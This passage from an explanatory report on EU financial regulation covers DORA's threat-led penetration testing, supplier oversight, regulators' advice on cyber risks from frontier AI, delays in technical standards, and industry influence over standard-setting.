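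An outside company then studies the firm as an attacker would. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and revealing posts by employees. It also identifies groups that might attack the firm and describes how they work. The leader of the control team chooses at least three attack scenarios from the company's proposals. Together, the scenarios in the company's report must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. No more than one may be based on a threat that nobody has yet observed.

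The attack lasts at least twelve weeks and takes place on live systems. Testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, destroy equipment without authorisation or attack systems outside the agreed scope. They report to the control team and the authority every week. Testers have less time than a real attacker and must obey the law, so the control team can give them a "leg-up" if they get stuck, such as access to an internal network. This allows the test to cover the defences further in as well. If the blue team notices the attack, the control team has to stop the alarm from escalating and find a way to continue in secret. The control team's leader may suspend the test if it risks causing real damage.

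Afterwards the leader tells the blue team what happened. The testers and the blue team each write a report, then replay the attack together step by step, comparing what the testers did with what the blue team saw. They also work together on questions the test left open. The firm must then send the authority a summary and a remediation plan that gives, for each weakness, the root cause, the proposed repair, the person or department responsible and the expected completion date.

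The table shows the dates for a hypothetical bank that uses every time limit in full, runs the attack test for the minimum period and gets each approval on the same day.

| Step | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority notifies the bank | | 1 March 2027 |
| Bank submits a project plan | 3 months | 1 June 2027 |
| Bank submits the scope | 6 months from notification | 1 September 2027 |
| Threat intelligence is ready | None; usually about 4 weeks | 29 September 2027 |
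| Attack ends | At least 12 weeks | 22 December 2027 |
| Testers report | 4 weeks from the end of the attack | 19 January 2028 |
| Blue team reports; both sides replay the attack | 10 weeks from the end of the attack | 1 March 2028 |
| Bank submits its summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports | 26 April 2028 |

The whole process takes almost fourteen months, and real approvals will add to that.

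After the test, the authority issues an attestation that it followed the rules. The attestation lists the dates, the functions covered and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. It doesn't have to include the results, so a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag. Its purpose is to let authorities in other countries accept the test, so that the bank doesn't have to repeat it for each of them. The authority in the firm's home country normally leads the test. Authorities in other countries where the firm operates have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign an official of their own.

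I think the lack of a pass mark is defensible.

If a firm had to keep its attackers from reaching a certain number of flags, it would have a reason to propose easy scenarios and flags that are hard to reach, much as banks had a reason to report low default estimates. The RTS is weaker on repair, because it sets a deadline for submitting the plan to fix a weakness but not for fixing it, and the firm proposes the completion dates itself. At Citigroup, reviews had found many of the faults in the trading controls before 2022, but the firm had not fixed all of them in time.

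### Rules for the testers

DORA requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability", a standard too vague to check. The RTS turns it into a list of specific requirements. An outside testing company must supply at least five references from earlier work. Its team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each, and together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The threat intelligence company needs three references. Both companies must carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence, and when the test ends they must securely delete any passwords they obtained. The testers must also remove any malware they installed.

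An official can verify all this from CVs and contracts. But experience is only a rough sign of skill, and the rule assumes that enough experienced testers exist. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire people who don't meet the criteria if it takes and records measures against the added risk. The attestation should apparently disclose this, but the annex refers to a paragraph of the RTS that doesn't exist.

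A firm may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves, but every third test must use external testers. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology company for at least a year. The threat intelligence must always come from outside. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly may use only external testers.

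### What the drafters took from TIBER-EU

DORA required the ESAs to write the standard "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", a voluntary scheme for such tests that the ECB and the national central banks had already published in 2018. The ESAs also needed the ECB's agreement.

The RTS copies the scheme's roles almost one for one, including the control team, the blue team and the group of officials at the authority. It also includes details that are based on experience with the scheme and would be hard to work out in theory. In the recitals, the European Commission cites this experience as the reason for the twelve-week minimum, for assigning two officials to each test, for choosing the leader of the control team carefully and for holding meetings with everyone involved. But the recitals contain no figures from earlier tests, so a reader can't judge whether eight weeks would have been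 enough. RTS 6 includes no justification from experience for its doubled-load test.

The existing practice almost certainly made drafting easier, but the standard was still late. The Commission adopted the RTS on 13 February 2025, four weeks after DORA began to apply, and it entered into force on 8 July. The delay probably did little harm, because a firm has to start a test only when its authority tells it to, and it may follow TIBER-EU wherever the scheme is consistent with the law.

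Another advantage is that the method adapts to new threats. The RTS prescribes who does what and for how long, but each test begins with new research into current attackers, so nobody has to amend the standard when criminals change their techniques. Adversarial tests of AI models could work the same way. However, the method doesn't supply public evidence that it works, because neither DORA's articles on these tests nor the RTS requires anyone to publish results.

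### Two drafts the Commission rejected

The ESAs had no comparable scheme to copy for DORA's rules on suppliers, and the Commission sent back two of their drafts.

One contained the templates for the supplier register. The ESAs submitted it on time, on 17 January 2024, and the Commission rejected it on 3 September, more than three months after the Commission's deadline. They disagreed about which code a firm should use to identify a supplier. The ESAs had chosen the Legal Entity Identifier, which companies use worldwide. The Commission wanted firms to be able to use the European Unique Identifier instead for suppliers registered in the EU, which get that code free.

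In ESMA's *ESAs respond to the European Commission’s rejection of the technical standards* (2024), the agencies objected that a second code would make entries harder to verify, add to firms' work and possibly delay the selection of critical suppliers, which depended on the registers. The Commission kept both codes. According to JD Supra's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information*, the final templates entered into force on 22 December 2024, 26 days before DORA applied to firms. The ESAs still named the critical suppliers in 2025, as planned.

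The other draft concerned subcontracting. A bank may buy a service from a software company that runs it on another company's cloud, in a data centre owned by a third company. DORA asked the ESAs to specify what a firm must "determine and assess" when a supplier subcontracts services that support critical functions. Article 5 of their draft went further and, as Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules* explains, would have required firms to have contracts that let them monitor the supply chain and see the agreements between a supplier and its subcontractors.

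The ESAs submitted this draft on 17 July 2024, and the Commission rejected it on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply, according to European Pensions' *ESAs accept EC’s rejection of draft DORA RTS on subcontracting*. In its letter, quoted in Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*, the Commission said that monitoring the chain was "not within the scope of the mandate". In EIOPA's *ESAs' Opinion on the draft Regulatory Technical Standard on subcontracting under DORA* (2025), published on 7 March, the ESAs accepted the Commission's changes and proposed no others. The Commission adopted the standard later that month.

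| Standard | ESAs' draft due | In force | Compared with DORA's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | 17 January 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 26 days before |
| Attack tests | 17 July 2024 | 8 July 2025 | Almost 6 months after |
| Subcontracting | 17 July 2024 | 22 July 2025 | 6 months after |

The Commission had a reasonable legal case for removing Article 5, on subcontracting, since an agency can't extend its own mandate. But DORA still requires firms to assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would impair their ability to monitor a service. They must now make that assessment without a standard that obliges suppliers to agree to disclosure, which is likely to be hardest for small firms that buy from very large suppliers.

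### Overseeing the suppliers directly

Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). A single bank has little influence over a supplier that serves thousands of other customers, so DORA lets the ESAs designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

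To decide which suppliers are critical, the ESAs consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how many systemically important firms rely on it, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the agencies applied these criteria by collecting data from firms' registers and assessing the suppliers with national supervisors. They gave the suppliers they considered critical a chance to respond.

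The first list, ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), appeared on 18 November 2025 and has 19 names. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, software companies such as SAP and Oracle, the data provider Bloomberg, the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini, the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the data-centre operator Equinix. No company on the list specialises in developing AI models.

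One of the ESAs acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to how the supplier installs security updates. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total.

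Rejecting a recommendation doesn't trigger the penalty. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat may not be very credible against a supplier that is on the list because firms can't easily replace it.

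Many of the suppliers are American. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated as critical. The overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control this gives the EU over cloud providers.

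### The ESAs' statement on frontier AI

By mid-2026, the most capable AI models could find and exploit software flaws much faster than human experts. On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning about attacks using such models. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) backed the warning the same day and described DORA and the AI Act as a solid foundation (ESMA, *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI*, 2026).

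The European Supervisory Authorities followed with their own advice on 31 July. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) encourages firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage attacks. Examples in its annex include automatically installing security updates on high-risk systems, continuously scanning for weaknesses, keeping backups that don't share the main system's risks, and running drills in which several systems fail at once.

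The ESAs present the annex as a set of illustrations that "does not establish additional requirements". They are firmer in the main text, where they say that firms should set up governance for these risks "without delay" and that supervisors should make sure top management is committed to reducing them. Neither part sets a deadline for installing urgent updates or a minimum frequency for scans, so a supervisor could hardly penalise a firm for missing a target in the statement. Supervisors can still set deadlines for work on such expectations. According to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*, the ECB had already written to the largest banks, asking each for a comprehensive action plan by the end of October.

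The agencies produced this advice in weeks, whereas the RTS on attack tests entered into force two and a half years after DORA was adopted. The agencies could work this quickly because the binding duties already existed and they only had to suggest how to apply those duties to a new threat.

The ESAs also warn in the annex that periodic checks, "e.g., annual penetration tests", may no longer be enough against attackers who use AI, yet DORA requires a threat-led test only every three years. Supervisors can shorten that interval for a particular firm without changing the law. One of the test's scenarios needn't reflect an observed threat, so a firm can use it to imitate an attack by a more capable AI model than criminals are known to have.

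The ESAs are adding AI-related risks to how they examine critical suppliers and expect to cover them in their 2027 examinations. The list of critical suppliers may also grow. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a meeting about DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct oversight. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) attributes this to financial firms' growing dependence on these companies. Under DORA's criteria, a developer would qualify because many important firms rely on its service and can't easily replace it. The overseer would then examine the risks the service poses to those firms, but not most of what a dangerous model could do elsewhere.

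## Where the time goes in financial rulemaking

Most of the technical standards described so far were late, and officials were working on hundreds of others at the same time. According to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025), financial laws of the 2019–2024 legislative term empowered it to adopt around 430 Level 2 acts. That is about one every three working days over five years. Arnal notes that the latest banking package alone contains about 140 new mandates for the EBA, covering guidelines as well as technical standards.

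### The 115 shelved acts

On 1 October 2025 the Commission told the ESAs and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority that it would not adopt 115 of the 430 acts before October 2027. A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs on the de-prioritisation* (2025) reports that the Commission considered these acts "non-essential" for making the underlying laws work and achieving the EU's policy goals. The Commission had consulted Parliament, the Council and staff of the agencies, according to A&L Goodbody's *European Commission de-prioritises the adoption of 115 Level 2 acts* (2025).

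The official list from the European Commission (2025) includes no reasons for individual choices. The law requires the Commission to adopt 83 of the 115 acts, and the other 32 are optional. Of the 83, 51 had a scheduled date, and for 19 of them that date had already passed. A letter can't change a deadline set in law, so the Commission plans to propose amending or repealing its powers to adopt these acts when the laws come up for revision.

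Firms can easily do without some of the acts, such as two that would have prescribed the layout of prospectuses and their summaries, down to the font size. Others concern risk more directly. One was to set criteria for the data banks use in their market risk models. Another was to specify when a bank may disregard an "overshooting", a day on which its trading loss exceeds the model's estimate.

A duty still applies when the act meant to explain it is shelved. CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* gives the example of investment funds that make loans. EU law now presumes that such funds are closed-ended, so investors can't withdraw their money whenever they like. A technical standard was to specify what a fund must do to be open-ended. Regulation Tomorrow reported that ESMA had already delayed its draft by six months from the original deadline of April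 2025. A manager who wants to launch an open-ended fund must now work from the general wording of the law, which supervisors in different countries may interpret differently.

Arnal thinks the Commission should have repealed the unnecessary powers, because postponing them prolongs the uncertainty. The fund manager would then at least know not to wait for a standard, though repeal would not clarify what the law requires.

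The backlog has since grown. ESMA had not publicly submitted the two prospectus standards by December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Listing Act*. In a letter of 2 June 2026, ESMA (2026) postponed consultations on five more standards and guidelines, one of which was due in March 2025, because a pending reform of market supervision could make them obsolete. It also asked the Commission to consider repealing 19 mandates for regular reports or making them optional. ESMA wrote that each mandate had been justified when the legislators adopted it, but that together they increasingly limited how it could use its staff.

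### Sustainable finance: 22 months without the standards

The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) requires fund managers and other financial firms to disclose how they take account of sustainability risks and the harm their investments may do to people and the environment. The ESAs had to draft most of the technical standards by 30 December 2020, and the duties began on 10 March 2021.

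That left ten weeks for decision and scrutiny, which normally take up to six months. If the ESAs had delivered on the last permitted day and the other institutions had used their normal time, the standards would have arrived at the end of June. The European Commission (2020) admitted that this had been "a very challenging deadline" from the outset.

The pandemic then lengthened the public consultation. The Commission nevertheless insisted that the duties did not depend on the standards, as Macfarlanes' *Delay to the Disclosure Regulation Level 2 RTS confirmed* (2020) reported. From March 2021, firms therefore had to comply with "high level and principle-based requirements", as quoted in Linklaters' *EU Commission confirms delay to SFDR Level 2 rules*.

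The ESAs had submitted a draft on 4 February 2021. Three weeks later, they issued a joint statement encouraging national supervisors to refer firms to the draft in the meantime (European Supervisory Authorities, 2021). Firms could work from it, but the Commission could still change the text.

In July the Commission decided to combine 13 standards in a single act that would apply from July 2022. It later moved the date to 1 January 2023 because of the standards' "length and technical detail", according to the letter reproduced in Finadium's *Information regarding regulatory technical standards under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation 2019/2088*. Combining them spared firms a series of separate changes but delayed the drafts finished first until the last was ready. Ten revised versions of these standards are now among the 115 shelved acts.

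### The clearing account: late even if everyone is on time

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivatives trade and guarantees payment to each if the other defaults. EU firms clear many of their interest-rate derivatives in London, where EU authorities would have limited control in a crisis. EMIR 3, a revision of the EU's derivatives law, therefore requires firms with large positions to keep an "active account" at a clearing house in the EU. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *EMIR* puts the threshold at €3 billion of the relevant derivatives. The largest users must also clear a representative selection of trades through the account.

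The law entered into force on 24 December 2024, and the duty began on 25 June 2025. ESMA had six months to draft the standard, so its deadline fell one day before firms had to comply. Even if every institution had met its deadline, the standard would normally have arrived about six months after the duty began.

ESMA moved quickly, opening its consultation a week before the legislators signed the law and delivering the draft on 19 June 2025. The Commission made no changes but took more than four months to adopt it, as the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 648/2012* (2025) shows. Parliament and the Council then examined the standard, which entered into force on 26 February 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU EMIR 3* (2026).

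For eight months, firms had to clear a "representative" selection without a binding definition of the word. The standard sets numbers that a bank could hardly have guessed from the law. It divides derivatives into subcategories by maturity and trade size, and firms must identify the five they use most in each of three classes of euro derivatives, four in each of two classes of short-term euro derivatives, and one in each of two classes of Polish zloty derivatives.

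The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA (2026), complains that firms had to consider implementing the duty twice, first from the law alone and then from the standard. It gives no estimate of the cost. A firm that followed ESMA's draft from June would have had little to redo, because the Commission adopted the draft unchanged, but nobody could have known in advance that it would.

Supervisors eased the problem by postponing the first reports. In December 2025, ESMA (2025) said it expected them by July 2026, but they had to include data going back to 25 June 2025. Firms therefore had to report under the new standard for months before it was in force.

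### Seven standards compared

| Standard | Law adopted | Draft due | Commission adopted standard | Duty began | Standard applied | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of bank models | June 2013 | December 2014 | October 2021 | January 2014 | April 2022 | Disputes, a pending global reform, staff shortages |
| Trading controls | May 2014 | July 2015 | July 2016 | January 2018 | January 2018 | Data systems not ready, late standards |
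| Investment labels | November 2014 | March 2016 | March 2017 | January 2018 | January 2018 | Parliament's veto, a divided agency board |
| Payment security | November 2015 | January 2017 | November 2017 | September 2019 | September 2019 | Dispute over access to accounts, shops not ready |
| Sustainability disclosures | November 2019 | December 2020 | April 2022 | March 2021 | January 2023 | Unrealistic deadline, pandemic, long review |
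| Technology subcontracting | December 2022 | July 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 | Legal review of the agencies' mandate |
| Clearing account | November 2024 | June 2025 | October 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 | Unrealistic deadline |

In the seven cases, the time from law to working standard ranged from 15 months to almost nine years, with a median of about three years. These cases aren't representative, because troubled standards are better documented. In six of them, the Commission took longer than its initial three months to adopt the agency's draft. The exception was the first version of the investment labels, which the Commission adopted in under three months and Parliament then vetoed.

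Unrealistic deadlines are the easiest cause of delay to remove. Legislators can set a realistic deadline by counting back from the date a duty starts, allowing six months for decision and scrutiny and some time for firms to prepare. However, a realistic deadline doesn't always prevent delay. The draft standard on trading controls was due eighteen months before the original start date, and the start still slipped by a year.

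Disputes between institutions took longer to resolve, but they did not always waste time. The argument over payment start-ups produced measurable performance rules for banks' interfaces. By contrast, the veto of the investment labels contributed to a year's delay, and the formula that followed still misled buyers.

The time spent on legal review is the hardest to measure. In the subcontracting case, the Commission published its objection that the agencies had exceeded their mandate. In the clearing case, it changed nothing and didn't explain in its memorandum why adoption took four months.

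Industry readiness is a separate constraint, as the online shops showed in 2019. Earlier standards would have helped here too, but the shops would still have had to do the programming.

### Should duties wait for their standards?

Legislators sometimes avoid the gap by delaying a duty until its technical standard is in force. They did this for payment security, and EMIR 3 does it for a new way of calculating which firms must use a clearing house. But EMIR 3 let the active account requirement apply without a standard in force.

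In the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on simplifying the Union's financial services regulation* (2025), finance ministers asked for laws and their Level 2 acts to apply simultaneously "as a rule". They also wanted new requirements to take effect only twice a year, and laws to contain fewer and clearer powers to adopt Level 2 acts. Such conclusions don't bind the Commission. It dismissed the ministers' request for dedicated simplification packages for finance, according to Roux (2025), in *What would EU finance rules simplification look like?*

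The Commission's market integration and supervision package of December 2025, still under negotiation in June 2026, would let ESMA issue no-action letters in more situations, for example where market developments make compliance disproportionately burdensome. It would not solve the basic problem that a no-action letter can't suspend a duty. ESMA issued its first such letter on 29 April 2020, and new disclosure duties for financial benchmarks still began the next day without their Level 2 rules.

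ISDA goes further and proposes a general rule that duties begin only after their standards are final and firms have had time to prepare, unless legislators decide otherwise in a particular law. It also wants the Commission to be able to suspend legal requirements temporarily, as it already can for the duty to clear derivatives.

Its general rule would prevent another clearing-account problem, but it would also let the Commission hold up a duty by not adopting the standard. This is a real risk, because the Commission has just shelved 83 acts it is legally required to adopt. Legislators could set a final date on which the duty begins with or without its standard. ISDA rejects this because firms would face the same uncertainty as before if the standard was still missing as the date approached. For a safety duty, that uncertainty seems less harmful than an indefinite delay, especially if a usable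 draft exists by then.

### Is national supervision the cause?

Arnal sees delay as a symptom of EU financial law both delegating too much and putting too much detail into Level 1. Insurers, for example, face a mass of secondary rules on calculating and reporting their capital, which are hard to keep up with because they are updated frequently. An example of too much detail in Level 1 is the time allowed for settling a securities trade, which is fixed in an EU regulation. The EU therefore had to amend the law to shorten it, whereas the US regulator shortened the US period to one day by changing its own rules.

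Arnal attributes both problems to the 27 countries having separate supervisors. Legislators don't trust them all to apply a broad principle in the same way, so they limit discretion with detailed rules wherever they can. Simply replacing the detail with principles would make national differences worse. Arnal therefore proposes first removing redundant rules and comparing supervisors' practices. Later, the EU would give the ESAs more power to supervise and to update technical values within limits set by Parliament and the Council.

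The history of bank models supports part of this explanation, since the EBA wanted a binding standard because national supervisors assessed models differently. But the explanation is weakest in banking, because the ECB had supervised the largest banks directly for about a decade when legislators gave the EBA its latest batch of mandates. Arnal could reply that the same rules cover thousands of smaller banks under national supervision. Even so, the ECB found it needed to write its own detailed guide to internal models, so a central supervisor needs technical detail too.

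The British comparison also supports Arnal's argument less than it seems to. The FCA can change technical rules without going back to Parliament, but it kept its own version of RTS 6 after Brexit, so a single national regulator makes rules easier to change but does not necessarily make them shorter.

Political bargaining may also explain much of the detail. FCCR's *Financial regulation* (2025), a paper from a Frankfurt research centre that wants lighter rules, attributes the detail to the need for proposals to satisfy 27 governments and many other interests. Arnal accepts that negotiators write detail into laws to secure agreement. Central supervision would not remove that incentive.

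Arnal's two complaints are also in tension, because moving a number out of Level 1 makes it easier to revise but adds to the mass of secondary rules. The Commission was able to relax the rule on how often customers must authenticate to view their accounts because the interval was in a technical standard. A count of mandates doesn't capture this benefit of delegation. But the benefit depends on someone using the power to revise, and the shelved acts include revisions of three existing standards on trading data.

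In the long term, Arnal would let the ESAs make such revisions themselves, within the limits of the *Meroni* doctrine. This would need support from governments that disagree about central supervision. When finance ministers discussed the Commission's package on 12 December 2025, some considered centralisation premature, according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*.

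## Who shapes financial standards, and who has the expertise to write them

If the ESAs could revise standards on their own, as Arnal proposes, firms would have even more reason to lobby them. After the 2008 crisis, critics accused European regulators of having been too close to the banks they supervised. Political scientists call this danger capture, meaning policy that systematically favours particular groups at the expense of the general interest. Some studies measure access (who takes part in rulemaking), and others measure influence (whose wishes the final text reflects). Unequal access is easier to document, but it doesn't prove unequal influence, because an agency can read a bank's comments and reject them.

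### Who answers consultations

*Who feeds information to regulators?* (Beyers and Arras, 2019) identified who took part in 358 consultations that ten EU agencies held in 2013 and 2014. The table shows each group's share of the responses at the three financial agencies, at the food safety agency and in the whole sample.

| Agency | Regulated industry | Other business | Consumer groups, unions and other NGOs | Experts | Public authorities |
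|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA (banking) | 86.2% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| ESMA (securities) | 68.6% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| EIOPA (insurance and pensions) | 61.3% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| EFSA (food) | 29.2% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| All ten agencies | 57.7% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

At the EBA, consumer groups, unions and other NGOs submitted about ten responses (1.7%) in two years, spread over 57 consultations. Agencies can improve on this somewhat by consulting earlier, since Beyers and Arras found that consultations early in policymaking attract more participants from outside the regulated industry. But technical standards come late by design, after Parliament and Council have settled the main choices.

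*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Redert, 2021) examines 10,930 responses to 432 consultations held by the three financial agencies and their predecessors from 2004 to 2014. Redert expected a wider range of groups to take part after the crisis because it had hurt so many people outside finance. Some new consumer groups and unions appeared after the 2011 reforms, but they mostly stayed on the margins, while financial firms became more central. The EBA's consultations became more varied partly because fewer businesses answered them. The average number of respondents fell from 19 to 9.

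A recent case looks much the same. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the EBA consulted on standards for transactions large enough to matter for a bank's safety. The page for the EBA's *Consultation on Technical standards on prudentially material transactions under CRD* (2025) lists six responses, five from banking and financial industry associations and one from a federation of Nordic finance unions.

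Pagliari and Young also found, in *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, that few groups from outside business take part in financial consultations. Companies sometimes oppose each other, as banks and payment start-ups did over screen scraping, and the regulator then hears more than one side. This helps the public only when its interest matches some company's.

### From draft to final text

Measuring influence requires comparing drafts with final texts. *Lobbying across venues in EU financial regulation* (Cencig, 2021) does this for 14 sets of securities rules from 2009 to 2017, including MiFID II and the investment labels. It uses about 4,190 responses to consultations by the Commission on Level 1 laws and by ESMA on Level 2 rules.

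A computer program used the wording of each response to place it on a scale from light to strict regulation. Cencig then compared these positions with the institution's position before and after the consultation. Respondents score higher if the institution moves towards them. Suppose a bank stands at 2, a consumer group at 9 and ESMA's draft at 7, where 10 is the strictest. If the final standard is at 5, ESMA has moved towards the bank and away from the consumer group, so the bank scores higher.

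Respondents were modestly less successful at ESMA than at the Commission. In the simplest model the gap is 0.145, on a measure that ran in practice from about 0.2 to 1.4. A second model, in which the gap depends on the type of respondent and the number of questions asked, implies a gap of about 0.14 for a firm answering a consultation of average length. Cencig emphasises a much larger gap of 0.535 from the second model, but this applies only to a non-business respondent answering a consultation with a single question, and the shortest consultation in the data had 22.

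Firms and trade associations sent 90% of the responses to ESMA but were no more successful than other respondents. Lobbying budgets and the number of meetings with Commission officials made no measurable difference either.

Cencig also examined in detail the rules for credit rating agencies, the companies that assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and MiFID II, which is far more complex. Lobbyists won considerable changes on corporate governance and conflicts of interest when the Commission drafted the rules for credit rating agencies, but ESMA's final standards for the agencies hardly differed from its drafts. ESMA accepted a larger share of the comments on MiFID II.

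These results count against the idea that industry simply dictates the standards, but the method misses much of what matters in a safety rule because Cencig removed all numbers from the texts before running the program. When the EBA raised the limit for exempt online payments from €10 to €30, a program of this kind would not have detected the change.

The measurement also starts with the published draft, so it misses any earlier lobbying in private. Only 6% of the stakeholder meetings that ESMA disclosed between July 2016 and September 2018 were with public authorities, consumer and citizens' groups, universities or think tanks. Even when lobbyists get the change they wanted, this doesn't prove that lobbying caused it, because the agency may have had its own reasons. Cencig also worked for AFME, a trade association for banks, as part of the research.

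Other studies suggest that the industry's influence depends on circumstances. Chalmers, in *Unity and conflict*, examined six Commission proposals and argues that financial firms succeed when they are united, which includes staying silent rather than contradicting each other. Commain (2022) compared the first proposals for Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the crisis, with the enacted rules on 29 issues, and found that banks' lobbying failed where the conditions that favour it were missing. Both studies cover earlier or more political stages of rulemaking than the drafting of an ESA's technical standards, so they can't show how often a firm gets a particular threshold changed.

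### Seats in the stakeholder groups

Besides holding open consultations, the ESAs must consult permanent stakeholder groups on technical standards and guidelines. There are four groups, one each for banking, securities, insurance and occupational pensions. Each group has 30 members, selected by the agency it advises. When Redert studied the groups, members served two-and-a-half-year terms, and the rules reserved five seats in each group for independent academics. The agency had to divide the other seats in balanced proportions among the industry, its employees, consumers and other users of financial services, and small businesses. A group can also ask its agency to investigate a suspected breach of EU law.

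When the rules changed in 2020, the investors' federation BETTER FINANCE complained in *EU Citizens as Users sidelined in favour of Financial Industry* (2020) that the balance requirement no longer applied to the whole group, only to its industry members.

A group with balanced membership may still not work in a balanced way. In early 2020, Redert and a colleague, Peter Bursens, interviewed 13 members of the banking, insurance and pensions groups. Eleven said discussions were mainly meant to reach a compromise, and some had changed their minds as a result. But eleven also said they or other members defended their own interests in meetings. When members can't agree, the group's advice records the minority's view.

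The main problem was consumer representatives' limited capacity. Many discussions depended on details known only to the agency and the regulated firms, such as the percentages to use when valuing an insurer's liabilities. Small working groups write the first draft of the advice without pay, so business representatives often take the lead, while consumer representatives have to choose a few topics. In Redert's *The difficult role of consumer groups in the shaping of financial regulation*, a member whose organisation had a yearly budget of €240,000 describes sitting next to the representative of an association with combined assets of almost €10 trillion. Some members reportedly never spoke during their term.

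The sample is small, with only thirteen interviews and none with a member of ESMA's group. But the two business representatives, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap in expertise, often agreed with the others about it. ESMA's group also had difficulty with technical detail when it declined to give an opinion on RTS 6. Reserved seats give consumers access, but they do little to help a representative who has nobody to analyse a 200-page draft.

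### Finance Watch and other counterweights

In 2010, members of the European Parliament warned that the imbalance in lobbying and expertise was "a danger to democracy" and called for an organisation that could analyse financial rules on the public's behalf. The result was Finance Watch, which has received EU funding. *From outsiders to insiders* (Kastner, 2017) reports that Finance Watch spent about €330,000 in its first 18 months on work such as publications, meetings and research. Deutsche Bank alone spent about €1.99 million on lobbying for financial reforms at EU level in 2012.

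Civil society groups have won some arguments. Kastner (2016), in *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms*, found that they worked with members of the European Parliament after the financial crisis to pass reforms that the industry opposed. The Sheffield research institute SPERI's *EU mortgage reforms and the shifting power of civil society* describes the EU's mortgage law as a case in which the industry did not get everything it wanted. However, these successes came in Level 1 legislation, and Kastner stresses that the public was paying attention. Few people follow consultations on technical questions such as how to estimate a bank's losses after a default.

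Parliament can also object to a technical standard, as it did with the investment labels. *European Supervisory Authorities* (Baran, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2016) found that Parliament's scrutiny of Level 2 was mostly informal and depended on the dedication of individual members. The Council had not managed to set up anything as effective. A Munich financial industry initiative commissioned the study, which is mainly concerned with agencies burdening firms too much. But if Parliament lacks the staff to notice an excessive rule, it will probably also miss one that is too weak.

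The ESAs must also publish a cost-benefit analysis and explain how they used the comments they received. This is stricter than the Commission's practice for its own legislative proposals. In its guidelines, the Commission invites officials to say why they rejected suggestions, but Cencig found that they usually don't. An explanation lets outsiders check which requests an agency accepted, but it can't make up for missing comments.

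Cost-benefit analysis has a similar weakness. Firms know what a new control will cost them, but its benefits are spread among people who may never learn that it protected them. An agency that relies on the figures it receives will therefore tend to have better evidence of costs than of benefits. The lobbying studies described here do not test whether either requirement changes the final standards.

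### Where the experts work

Firms have much of the relevant knowledge because they acquire it by doing business. A bank learns which borrowers default by lending to them, and a trading firm learns how its algorithms fail by running them. A consumer group would have to pay for the same knowledge, and often couldn't buy it because the data are confidential. Beyers and Arras point out that firms also have a reason to provide information selectively.

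A regulator can reduce its dependence by hiring specialists. Cencig compared the people responsible for rating agency rules at the two institutions. At the Commission, none of these senior officials had worked in finance, and for a time it had no unit for the subject. Officials also have to change posts regularly, which disperses any expertise they build up. To fill the gap, the Commission held two consultations in 2008 and commissioned a report from an expert group of industry representatives.

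ESMA set up a specialised unit as soon as it took over supervising rating agencies. The unit grew from five people to twelve during 2011, and to eighteen by the end of 2012. The unit's head came from the Dutch markets supervisor, and ESMA's executive director came from the British one. Cencig links this expertise to the finding that lobbyists had little success with ESMA's standards for rating agencies. The two cases fit that explanation, but ESMA may also have changed its standards less because the Level 1 legislation left it less to decide.

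Some of the expertise comes from the industry. In November 2011, ESMA's management board discussed recruiting people who had worked for a rating agency. Such recruits know where a firm is likely to be weak, but they may also share its assumptions or hope to return to it. Cencig does not measure either effect.

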